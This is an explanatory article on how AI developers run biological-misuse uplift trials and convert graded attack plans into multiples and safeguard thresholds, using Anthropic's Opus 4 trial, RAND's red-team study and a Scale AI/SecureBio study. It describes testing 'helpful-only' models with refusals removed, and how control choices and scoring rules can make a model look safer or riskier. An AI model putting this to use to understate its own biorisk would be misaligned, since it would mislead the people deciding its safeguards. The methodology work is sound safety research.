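# Converting plan scores into uplift multiples and risk thresholds in biological misuse trials

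## What a plan-scoring trial measures and the multiple it reports

In a plan-scoring trial, people write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon or a laboratory protocol for producing a pathogen, but don't build anything. Some work with an AI model and some without, and experts grade what both groups write. AI developers run these trials to learn whether a model would make a biological attack easier for someone who lacks the training to carry one out, and use the results when deciding which safeguards a model needs before release.

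Plan-scoring trials, in which experts mark participants' plans, aim to measure uplift, the improvement in performance attributed to access to the model, compared with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. Some developers report uplift as a multiple, which is the mean score of the people who had the model divided by the mean score of the people who did not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety testing document published with those models, gives a multiple of 2.53 for Opus 4 and compares it with limits of 2.8 and 5.

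### Why evaluators grade plans

Developers worry about a real attack, but no experiment can include one, so they need a proxy. The simplest is a quiz that compares the model's answers to virology questions with those of specialists. This measures the model's knowledge but doesn't show what a person with little training could do with the model. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues for tests that involve real people, resemble the feared scenario and compare the model with the internet, the most accessible alternative.

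Laboratory trials resemble real misuse more closely than plan-scoring trials do, but they take far more resources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety laboratory. An ethics board approved it, and a panel of biosecurity, virology and national security experts advised on it. A developer that releases a new model every few months can hardly repeat such a trial for each release. Smaller laboratory studies take fewer resources but may be inconclusive. Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no uplift, but the protocols were fairly basic and the participants with only the internet also did surprisingly well, so a model had little room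 to help.

Scoring a written plan is a middle option between a quiz and a laboratory trial. A person can write a plan at a desk in a day or two without handling a dangerous organism, and the plan can cover a whole undertaking rather than one bench skill. But the grade measures only the document. Anthropic calls text-based trials "imperfect proxies" because a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to put into words. Anthropic also says in the system card that it is unsure how uplift on an evaluation translates into real-world uplift.

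### How a trial runs

Organisers recruit people who resemble the attacker they have in mind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial whose participants had no science or engineering background and no more than an undergraduate education. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set both a floor and a ceiling. For biological scenarios they wanted people who had completed at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related life science, and they turned away anyone who had finished a degree in the field. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

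The organisers then assign each participant to a group, ideally at random. The control group works without the AI model, usually with only the internet, and the assisted group has the same resources plus the model. Participants differ in background, diligence and search skill, and random assignment spreads those differences across the groups without being influenced by anyone's preferences. It works best with many participants, because in groups of eight or ten, chance can easily put two unusually able people in the same group.

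Trials often use a different version of the model from the one the public gets. A commercial model refuses many requests about weapons, so a trial that used it would test its refusals as well as its knowledge. Where it can, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards that make the model decline harmful requests. The multiple therefore measures how much the model could help someone who had got around its safeguards, which is more than it would help an ordinary customer.

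When time is up, experts grade every plan against a rubric, a written list of criteria for awarding points. Gupta and colleagues hid each plan's group from their graders, because graders who know which participants had the model may read those plans more generously or more harshly. A plan score is the share of rubric points a plan earned, from 0 to 100%. The organisers average the plan scores within each group and compare the averages.

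### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic's 2025 acquisition trial is the running example here because the company published the scores, multiples and limits together. Groups of 8–10 people, whom Anthropic contracted through SepalAI and Mercor, had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for a hypothetical adversary to acquire a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The assisted groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, along with a research tool and an "extended thinking" mode in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. Participants could use any software but received no guidance on how to use it. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric that covers the key steps of acquisition. Anthropic calls the trial controlled but does not explain in its account how it assigned people to groups.

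| Group | Mean plan score | Reported multiple | Score difference (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× | 42 − 25 = 17 points |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× | 63 − 25 = 38 points |

Anthropic does not explain the ±, which could be the spread of individual plan scores or the uncertainty of each average. Dividing the printed averages gives multiples of 2.52 (63 ÷ 25) and 1.68 (42 ÷ 25), slightly below the printed 2.53 and 1.70 (own arithmetic). Rounding can account for the difference. For example, a control mean of 24.9% and assisted means of 63.0% and 42.3% would round to the printed averages and give the printed multiples.

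The 1.70× figure for Sonnet 4 may understate what the released version could do, because participants used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic thought was likely to be less capable. For an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic reports 1.53× under Deloitte's updated rubric.

Every participant also had critical failures, errors that graders judged would by themselves make the plan fail. Anthropic reported that September that participants with Claude had substantially fewer of them than the control group. An average score of 63% therefore means that plans the graders expected to fail earned, on average, 63% of the available points. It does not mean the plans had anything near a 63% chance of success.

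Anthropic judged the multiples against limits from its own analysis of real-world threats. Under these limits, total uplift of at least 5×, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk, and uplift of at most 2.8× would keep risk at acceptable levels. Multiples between 2.8× and 5× fall into neither category. "Total uplift" is evidently the multiple. Anthropic does not define "raw uplift", but it most likely means a score difference of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 80 percentage points. Anthropic used similar limits for written plans as a precaution, although it considers such plans a much weaker proxy.

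Both multiples are below 2.8, but Anthropic ruled out the need for its stricter safeguards only for Sonnet 4. It considered Opus 4's 2.53× too close to rule out that need.

### The statistics in plain words

In an invented example, four people write plans using only the internet and score 10, 20, 20 and 30%. Four others can also use a model and score 40, 50, 50 and 60%.

The **mean** is the sum of a group's scores divided by the number of people in the group. For the eight plans here, the two group means are 20% and 50%. The **ratio** of the means is 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5, so a developer would report an uplift of 2.5×. The **difference** between them is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points.

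The **standard deviation** describes how far individual scores typically lie from their group's mean. In the control group, the distances from the mean of 20 are 10, 0, 0 and 10, and their squares add up to 200. Dividing by one less than the number of people gives 66.7 (200 ÷ 3), and the square root of that is about 8.2 points. The assisted group's scores are equally spread out, so its standard deviation is also 8.2.

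The **standard error** is how far the mean would typically differ from the true average if the organisers repeated the trial with a new group of the same size. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, here 8.2 ÷ 2 = 4.1 points. Recruiting more people reduces the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged, because people in a larger group still differ from one another about as much.

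A **confidence interval** expresses that uncertainty as a range. If organisers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In the example, combining the two groups' standard errors gives a standard error of √(4.1² + 4.1²) = 5.8 points for the difference. For two groups of four, the usual method multiplies this by 2.45 to get a margin of 14 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 16 to 44 points. The model clearly helped these invented participants, but the true gain could plausibly be 20 points or 40.

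Ratios can also be reported with intervals. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That study scored accuracy on sets of biology tasks, not attack plans, but its reporting is a useful model. Anthropic gave no such interval for its 2.53× figure.

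### From grades to a decision

Six steps lead from a marked plan to a decision about a model, and each adds an assumption to those before it.

| Step | In the Opus 4 trial | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | Deloitte marked each plan against a rubric | The rubric rewards the things that would make a real attempt succeed. |
| Score | Each plan received one overall score | Points are interchangeable, so good work on one part of a plan can make up for bad work on another. |
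| Comparison | Anthropic set the Claude groups beside an internet-only group | The control group shows what the assisted participants would have achieved without the model. |
| Multiple | Anthropic divided one mean by the other | The same ratio signals the same added danger wherever the control group starts. |
| Threshold | Anthropic set limits at 2.8× and 5× | A given multiple in plan scores corresponds to a known change in the risk of a real attack. |
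| Decision | Anthropic could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards for Opus 4 | The trial is precise enough to show on which side of a limit the model falls. |

Every participant's plan had critical failures, yet the group averages range from 25% to 63%. The second step uses only these averages to calculate the multiple, so the failures don't appear in it. A reader who sees only "2.53×" cannot tell whether the model made unworkable plans workable or just better written. A separate line in Anthropic's results shows that this trial was closer to the second case.

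### Who publishes such trials

Very few AI developers had run human uplift trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed seven developers that July and listed one such trial, by Anthropic. It recorded none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. The research organisation RAND had already used the same design with models from the summer of 2023. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues recount that RAND found no statistically significant difference in the viability of the plans, meaning that chance could readily explain any gap.

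In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) marked Anthropic down for leaving a human uplift trial out of its latest round of risk assessment. Anthropic then ran two such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts wrote a virology protocol, but none for its successor, Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists no trial for any of the flagship models it examined. It found no mention of a randomised uplift trial at OpenAI since the system card for GPT-5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been one of the models in a laboratory trial that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and helped to fund.

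Organizations outside that list have also begun publishing trials. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, had non-experts write attack plans in all four CBRN domains and confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one. Reflection AI tested Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, by giving 20 people five hours each to write a protocol for reconstructing a known virus. The ten who used Beam averaged 0.4 points, and the ten who used a rival model, Kimi K3, averaged 6.6. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi participant scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

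Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The low scores do suggest that most participants did not get very far with either model. But every participant had to rely solely on an AI model, and without an internet-only group, the trial cannot show how much either model adds beyond a search engine.

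## Choosing the group the assisted participants are compared with

In Anthropic's acquisition trial, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored on average 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, but 1.5 times as high as those with Claude Sonnet 4 (63 ÷ 42, own arithmetic). The first multiple estimates how much Opus 4 adds for someone who has only the internet, and the second estimates how much it adds for someone who already has Sonnet 4. A reader can't tell what a multiple measures without knowing which group's score is in the denominator.

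### What each comparison answers

| Denominator | Question the multiple answers | Likely size of the multiple |
|---|---|---|
| People with the internet but no AI | How much does this model add to a world without AI? | Large |
| People with the internet and ordinary AI search | How much does it add to what a search engine now gives everyone? | Smaller |
| People with the developer's previous model | How much does this release add? | Often close to 1 |
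| People with a rival model that anyone can use | Would an attacker gain by switching to this model? | Close to 1, or below 1 if the rival is better |
| Experts without AI | Does the model bring novices up to expert level? | Below 1 until it does |
| The model working alone | Does the person improve on the model's own answer? | Below 1 if people use the model badly |

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies and found that control groups varied widely. Some had only basic internet search, while others could consult human experts or use alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that a control group always has some technology. For instance, programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so a study of such an assistant measures what it adds to autocomplete.

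A rival model can be a poor choice as the only comparison. Reflection AI's trial gives Beam a multiple of 0.06 against Kimi K3 (0.4 ÷ 6.6, own arithmetic). This suggests that an attacker who can already download Kimi K3 would gain little from Beam, but it doesn't show whether Kimi K3 is harmless or very dangerous.

Experts without AI differ from assisted novices in training as well as in tools, so they are not a control group in the strict sense. Dividing the assisted novices' score by the experts' score shows what level the novices reached relative to experts, but not how much the model helped them. If the model alone outscores the people who used it, a better user could probably have got more out of it than the trial measured, because anyone can copy out a model's answer.

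A trial can include several comparison groups. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial that had both an internet-only group and a group using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. Each extra group requires more participants, but having both comparisons lets readers see what the new release adds as well as what AI adds overall.

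### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues from Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published a study that includes four of the groups used in these comparisons: novices with only the internet, novices with AI, experts without AI, and models alone. It had 57 novices and eight sets of biology tasks. Six sets consisted of questions, and two consisted of longer coding or design work.

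Ten participants from fields such as English and psychology answered the questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. This compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability matter less. But people could carry what they learned from the models into their next task without AI, which would raise the control score and lower the multiple. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. They did the longer tasks, typically one each, either with AI or without it.

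Assisted participants could use several models together, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. The result therefore reflects the AI available in mid-2025, and no developer can treat it as the multiple for its own model.

These are the mean scores that Zhang gives as numbers:

| Task set | Time limit | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
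|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 hours | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 hours | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
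| World Class Biology | 6 hours | – | – | – | – |
| ABC-Bench (one of three tasks) | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Assisted novices scored 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. That is 3.97 times the score of internet-only novices, 1.33 times that of experts and 1.00 times that of the average model alone (own arithmetic). A developer could truthfully describe this result as a roughly fourfold uplift over internet-only novices or as no improvement over the model alone.

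Zhang's overall figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) covers all eight sets. The study labels the interval as one for an odds ratio, which differs from a ratio of scores because odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Zhang also gives adjusted accuracies of approximately 5% without AI and over 17% with it. Odds at 5% are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. Multiplying the 5% itself by 4.16 would give 21%. The 4.16 therefore looks like an odds ratio, and the ratio of accuracies is nearer 3.4 (17 ÷ 5, own arithmetic). Only the 3.4 is comparable with a multiple such as Anthropic's 2.53, and even then the tasks and scoring are very different.

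Assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Part of that advantage may come from time, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the 1.5-hour sets. Models working alone often did better than the assisted novices. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored almost twice as high as they did. People did better than the models on Humanity's Last Exam, but a few participants had found its questions in full online, and the organisers stopped collecting answers early.

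Long-Form Virology was the only set on which assisted novices did not beat the control group, with a multiple of 0.92 (53.4 ÷ 58.2, own arithmetic). The organisers had given every participant the published paper that the task was built around. Zhang suspects that this changed the task from searching to reading. If so, giving the control group one document removed most of the model's advantage. Comparisons with an internet-only group can therefore differ greatly depending on what materials the organisers also provide.

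### Anthropic's 2023 reference point

In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic measures success "relative to what could be achieved using tools available in 2023". Paskov and colleagues call this kind of reference point a baseline and distinguish it from the control group, the people a trial compares its assisted participants with. Anthropic's baseline is the tools available in 2023, but its control group for Opus 4 used the internet as it was after 2023.

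Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so a control participant with internet access can read several in an hour without opening a chatbot. Zhang's control participants avoided Google's summaries by searching under the "Web" tab. Anthropic says that its control group had "basic internet resources" but does not say whether they could see AI summaries. If they could, the control score was probably higher than a 2023 control group's would have been, which would make the uplift multiple lower.

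The participants have changed too. Someone who has spent two years asking a chatbot to explain technical subjects may know more than a similar person did in 2023, or may have learned to break a problem into better questions. They would keep these advantages even if the browser blocked chatbots during the trial.

People who have come to rely on AI may refuse to work without it. The LessWrong forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* describes this problem among software engineers. Such refusals make new baseline data hard to collect, and the people who do agree may not be typical. The post proposes a fixed unit, the hours an unassisted engineer would have needed in 2022. Researchers would take these hours from old records of timed tasks.

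The equivalent for plan scoring would be to keep the control group's plans from an early trial and have experts regrade them alongside each new batch. Regrading matters because rubrics change, as Deloitte's did between Anthropic's trials. But the old control participants and the new assisted ones would come from different pools, so the organisers would lose the benefit of random assignment.

Each of these changes except the refusal to take part would make a recent control group too strong. The phrase "tools available in 2023" creates the opposite problem, because those tools included language models, such as the ones RAND tested. Anthropic does not list the tools it means, but if they include the chatbots of 2023, an internet-only group with no AI is weaker than the baseline and makes the multiple too high. It isn't clear which error is larger.

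### Uplift from one release and from all releases since 2023

Marginal uplift is what one release adds to the tools people already had. Cumulative uplift is what all releases since a fixed date have added in total. A developer can keep marginal uplift small at every release while cumulative uplift becomes large.

In a hypothetical series, novices with only internet access in 2023 score an average of 20% on a plan. Four models follow, and participants using each one score 1.3 times as high as participants using the previous tool.

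| Tool | Mean plan score | Marginal uplift | Cumulative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet in 2023 | 20.0% | – | – |
| Release 1 | 26.0% | 1.30× | 1.30× |
| Release 2 | 33.8% | 1.30× | 1.69× |
| Release 3 | 43.9% | 1.30× | 2.20× |
| Release 4 | 57.1% | 1.30× | 2.86× |

If the developer sets its limit at 2× and compares each model with the previous one, every release stays well below the limit at 1.3×. Compared with the 2023 internet, Release 3 is already over the limit, and Release 4 reaches 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 2.86×, which would also exceed Anthropic's lower limit of 2.8×. The total would be the same if four different companies made the four models, and each company could then say that it had added very little.

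An internet-only control group doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose that by Release 4, search summaries help people as much as Release 1 did. The control group then scores 26% instead of 20%, and the multiple falls from 2.86 to 2.20 (57.1 ÷ 26), although Release 4's capability hasn't changed. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. The reference point rises gradually, and nobody notices how much absolute capability has increased.

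Dividing Anthropic's published multiple for Opus 4 (2.53×) by its multiple for the older Sonnet 3.7 (1.53×) gives a rough marginal uplift of about 1.65× (own arithmetic). This estimate holds only if the control groups behind the two multiples had similar scores, and Anthropic does not report those scores.

Marginal uplift is the right measure when an attacker can use the older tool. Attackers can keep using a model whose weights are public, because nobody can take back the copies. They may not be able to use a developer's own previous model, since safeguards may block this use and the developer can withdraw the model. Subtracting the help of a model that the attacker can't use makes the new release look safer than it is. A developer needs the cumulative figure to decide whether models now need stronger safeguards than those of 2023.

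### The people and the conditions

Participants with more skill in biology usually have a lower multiple, because they score higher without help. Suppose a model adds 20 percentage points to anyone's plan score. A novice who would have scored 10% now scores 30%, a multiple of 3, while a biologist with a PhD goes from 50% to 70%, a multiple of 1.4. The biologist's plan is more worrying despite its lower multiple. Experts may also gain more points than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot the model's mistakes, so their multiple is not always lower. A report should give results for each group separately, as OpenAI did with its expert and student cohorts. Which group matters most depends on the threat model, the description of who might attack and how. Anthropic's threat model concerns individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science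 degree.

**Skill with AI** raises the multiple, because it helps the assisted group much more than the control group. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might do much better after six months of practice. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gave all participants four hours of training with language models before assigning them to groups. Some of Zhang's participants already had experience testing language models and writing prompts, which probably made the multiple higher than it would be for ordinary novices.

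Teams tend to have a lower uplift multiple than individuals. Team members can pool what they know and check one another's work, so a team without AI already has some of the help that a model gives a person working alone. Teams may instead have a higher multiple if only one member needs to know how to use the model well and the rest can follow.

A longer time limit can raise or lower the multiple. On most of Zhang's task sets, assisted participants' scores improved as they worked while control scores barely moved, so a longer limit widened the gap. For a plan that mostly needs patient reading, a longer limit could narrow it. If the control group would need a week to find what the model provides in an afternoon, a two-day limit produces a high multiple that would shrink by the end of the week, and real attackers may have months.

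**Low motivation** probably raises the multiple. Bored participants without AI can stop early and hand in very little, while those with AI can paste in the model's answer and still score well. Zhang found that assisted participants' responses often contained model-written text. Participants also can't be blinded to which group they are in, and those who expect to do badly without AI may not try as hard. A determined attacker would search for longer than a contractor paid by the hour, which would raise the control score. But they would also press the model harder, so a trial with unmotivated participants could still underestimate the danger.

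### Control participants who use AI anyway

Contamination occurs when members of the control group use AI against the rules. It lowers the multiple because the control group's scores move towards those of the assisted group. In a hypothetical trial, people score 20% with the internet and 60% with the model, so the true multiple is 3. If two of the ten control participants secretly use the model and score 60%, the control mean rises to (8 × 20 + 2 × 60) ÷ 10 = 28%, and the reported multiple falls to 60 ÷ 28 = 2.14. The model then appears to be well below a 2.8× limit that it actually exceeds.

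One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected cheating to be a much greater problem in these trials than in drug trials. Patients in a control group probably can't obtain an experimental drug, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Long studies in realistic settings give people more opportunities to cheat. Assisted participants can also pass on a model's answers to the control group in conversation, which affects the multiple in the same way as cheating.

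Organisers can guard against cheating in several ways. The laboratory trial supplied its own laptops, which participants could use only during study hours. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, so control participants could not ask strangers for help. That restriction may have raised the multiple, because it denied control participants a source of help that people outside a trial have, while assisted participants could still ask a model. Other trials could block websites, keep the groups on separate schedules or promise an amnesty to participants who later admit cheating.

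Removing control participants who cheated by using AI helps, but it can introduce a new bias. If they turned to AI because they were stuck, removing them leaves the more capable members of the control group. The control mean is then too high, and the multiple is still too low.

Zhang logged model use on the study's own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. Most participants in the written tasks worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for high scores, so they had little reason to cheat or to try hard. A bonus for good plans would give them more reason to do both, so organisers who pay one need stricter monitoring.

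### What a report must state about its control group

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that developers' published accounts often omit whether participants had a day or a week, or even whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something at length. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) offer 33 guidelines for such trials in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They ask researchers to define the population they mean to describe, separate people who are used to AI from those who aren't, monitor AI use, and publish each group's size, mean and standard deviation. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines makes studies better, but most of these details take very little effort to report.

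| What a reader needs to know | Opus 4 trial | Scale AI and SecureBio study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of the control group | "Basic internet resources" | Internet search and other sources, without language models |
| AI summaries in search results | Not stated | Avoided by using the "Web" tab |
| Participants' backgrounds | Outside contractors; education not stated | 10 people from mostly non-scientific fields, 47 with science or engineering backgrounds |
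| Experience with AI | Not stated | Some had tested models or written prompts |
| Assignment to groups | Not stated | 10 people alternated; the others worked either with AI or without |
| Time limit | Up to two days | 1.5 to 13 hours, depending on the task set |
| Pay | Not stated | $28 or $50 an hour |
| Checks for secret AI use | Not stated | Logs from the study's platform only |

A report should also give the date of the trial, because "internet only" described a different set of tools in 2023 than it does now. If the control group comes from an earlier trial, the report should say so, and say whether the same graders marked both sets of plans. Above all, developers should publish the control group's mean score next to the multiple, as Anthropic did for Opus 4, so that readers can work out how a different control score would change the multiple. In that trial, the control group averaged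 25% and the assisted group 63%. If AI search had raised the control group's mean to 30%, the multiple would have been 63 ÷ 30, or 2.1×.

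## Turning graded plans into a single score

Anthropic does not say how Deloitte turned rubric points into a plan score in the Opus 4 trial. Different scoring rules can rank the same two plans in opposite orders, so whether a model seems to help can depend on the rule chosen.

### Scoring rules

The simplest rule is equal points, in which every criterion counts the same. With weighted points, some criteria count more than others. With gated points, a plan that misses an early step gets nothing for the later steps that depend on it. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) uses this rule for its accuracy scores. Graders can also rate the whole plan on a short scale, such as 1 to 9, or mark it pass or fail. They can also count critical failures, as Anthropic does alongside its percentages.

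Suppose a rubric has five stages worth four points each, and a score below two on any stage counts as a critical failure. Ana's plan covers every stage but gets the first one badly wrong. Ben's plan handles the first three stages well but omits the last two.

| Invented plan | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

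| Scoring rule | Ana | Ben | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal points | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 11 ÷ 20 = 55% | Ana's |
| Weighted points (stage 1 counts three times) | 18 ÷ 28 = 64% | 19 ÷ 28 = 68% | Ben's |
| Gated points (a critical failure forfeits all later stages) | 1 ÷ 20 = 5% | 11 ÷ 20 = 55% | Ben's |
| Number of critical failures | 1 | 2 | Ana's |
| Pass or fail (any critical failure fails the plan) | Fail | Fail | Neither |

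If Ana had the model and Ben had only the internet, equal points would give a multiple of 1.45 (80 ÷ 55), weighted points 0.95, and gated points 0.09 (5 ÷ 55). Under pass-or-fail scoring, both plans score zero, so the multiple is undefined.

Gated points make sense if a bad first stage ruins everything after it and the writer can't correct the mistake. But a real attacker might notice the mistake and fix it. Ana's plan would then be far more dangerous than Ben's, which is missing two stages. Matthew Walsh (2024) made a similar objection in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, pointing out that under OpenAI's scoring, someone who makes one early error and gets everything else right scores about the same as someone who gets nothing right. He suggested that researchers look for patterns in which steps participants failed and why.

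If every rubric item is worth the same number of points, a plan can score high and still contain a fatal error. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7, one participant scored 91%, yet no participant produced a convincing plan without critical failures. Counting critical failures would reveal such errors, but not how hard each one would be to fix.

### RAND's red-team study

RAND's 15-team trial, published in January 2024, used expert ratings instead of a list of points. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest) describes 12 main teams of three researchers, with each team planning an attack under one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a language model the study calls LLM A, and a third had the internet and another model, LLM B. RAND assigned teams to scenarios and tools at random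 and did not name the models. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours.

Three extra teams, all with a model, worked on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. The third team was highly experienced with language models but lacked biological and operational experience.

Four experts rated the plans' biological feasibility and four others rated their operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first submitted ratings separately, then met for two days. For each plan, the expert with the lowest rating explained their rating first, followed by the expert with the highest and then the others. After the discussion, everyone submitted a final rating.

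The researchers combined the two kinds of rating into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with ratings of 3 and 3 gets √(3 × 3) = 3.0. A plan with ratings of 5 and 1 gets only √(5 × 1) = 2.2, although its ordinary average is also 3. They wanted this penalty for uneven ratings because an attack needs both parts to work.

| Mean score of the 12 main teams | Internet only (4 teams) | LLM A (4 teams) | LLM B (4 teams) | Both models together (8 teams) |
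|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on viability than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. When Mouton and colleagues analysed the two models separately, neither group of teams scored significantly differently from teams with only the internet (p = 0.87 for LLM A and 0.25 for LLM B). No plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale. The study could have detected a difference of about one point, so it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

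The choice of scoring rule affects even this result. If each plan had received the lower of its two ratings instead of their geometric mean, both groups would have averaged 2.94 (own arithmetic). With so few teams, neither result would show that the models helped or hurt.

The extra teams' scores varied much more. The two inexperienced teams scored 1.25 and 2.12, while the team with language model experience scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Only four experts rated that plan, without the panel discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 on average. Mouton and colleagues still concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. They attributed the top score mainly to careful reading of the academic literature. The models also had their safeguards on, and LLM A refused many detailed questions, so the result is weak evidence of what a model without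 safeguards, like those in Anthropic's trials, could have added.

Walsh argued that the ratings left out useful information. All the plans were unlikely to succeed, but possibly for different reasons, and comparing their content could show where defenders should intervene. Mouton and colleagues also acknowledged that two plans could each score 4.00 in biology for very different reasons, and proposed splitting the two broad criteria into smaller ones.

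### Why twice the score need not mean twice as good

An ordinal scale ranks things but doesn't show how far apart they are. Places in a race are ordinal, since the second-place runner didn't necessarily take twice as long as the winner. Most rubric scores are also ordinal as measures of plan quality. A plan that scores 60% has earned twice as many points as one that scores 30%, but the points are not equally hard to earn or equally important. The first 30% might be facts that anyone can look up in an afternoon, while the next 30% might take years of training.

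Anthropic says its grades reflect how close a participant's work came to a working solution. Such grades would be more informative than a ranking only if each extra point brought a plan closer to working by the same amount. That is doubtful if the plan that scored 91% still contained an error that would have made it fail.

Expert ratings have the same problem. On RAND's scale, nothing shows that going from 2 to 3 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. Even the order is not always obvious from the descriptions, since a plan rated 6 needs "minimal adjustment" and one rated 7 needs "moderate adaptation".

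A multiple also requires a true zero, a point on the scale that means none of the thing being measured. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because 0 degrees is the freezing point of water, not the absence of heat. RAND's scale has no zero, because the worst possible plan gets a 1.

Walsh described the top RAND team's score as almost double that of the corresponding teams. The top team scored 5.24 and the main teams with a model in that scenario averaged 2.81, a ratio of 1.86 (own arithmetic). If RAND had numbered the same nine ratings from 0 to 8, with the experts' opinions unchanged, the top team would have scored 4.24 and the other two would have averaged 1.59, a ratio of 2.67.

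Renumbering the rating scale can reverse a ranking when the score is a geometric mean. On the original scale, a plan rated 5 and 1 scores 2.2 and ranks above a plan rated 2 and 2, which scores 2.0. On a scale from 0 to 8, the first plan's ratings become 4 and 0, so it scores 0. The second plan's ratings become 1 and 1, so it scores 1 and ranks higher (own arithmetic).

A score of 0% means only that a plan met none of the rubric's criteria, so where zero falls depends on how many easy criteria the organisers include. Suppose the Opus 4 rubric had 100 points, so that the control group earned 25 and the assisted group 63. The table shows how the multiple changes if the organisers change the rubric but the plans stay the same (own arithmetic).

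| Change to the rubric | Control group | Assisted group | Multiple | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 ÷ 100 = 25.0% | 63 ÷ 100 = 63.0% | 2.52× | 38.0 points |
| Add ten easy points that everyone earns | 35 ÷ 110 = 31.8% | 73 ÷ 110 = 66.4% | 2.09× | 34.5 points |
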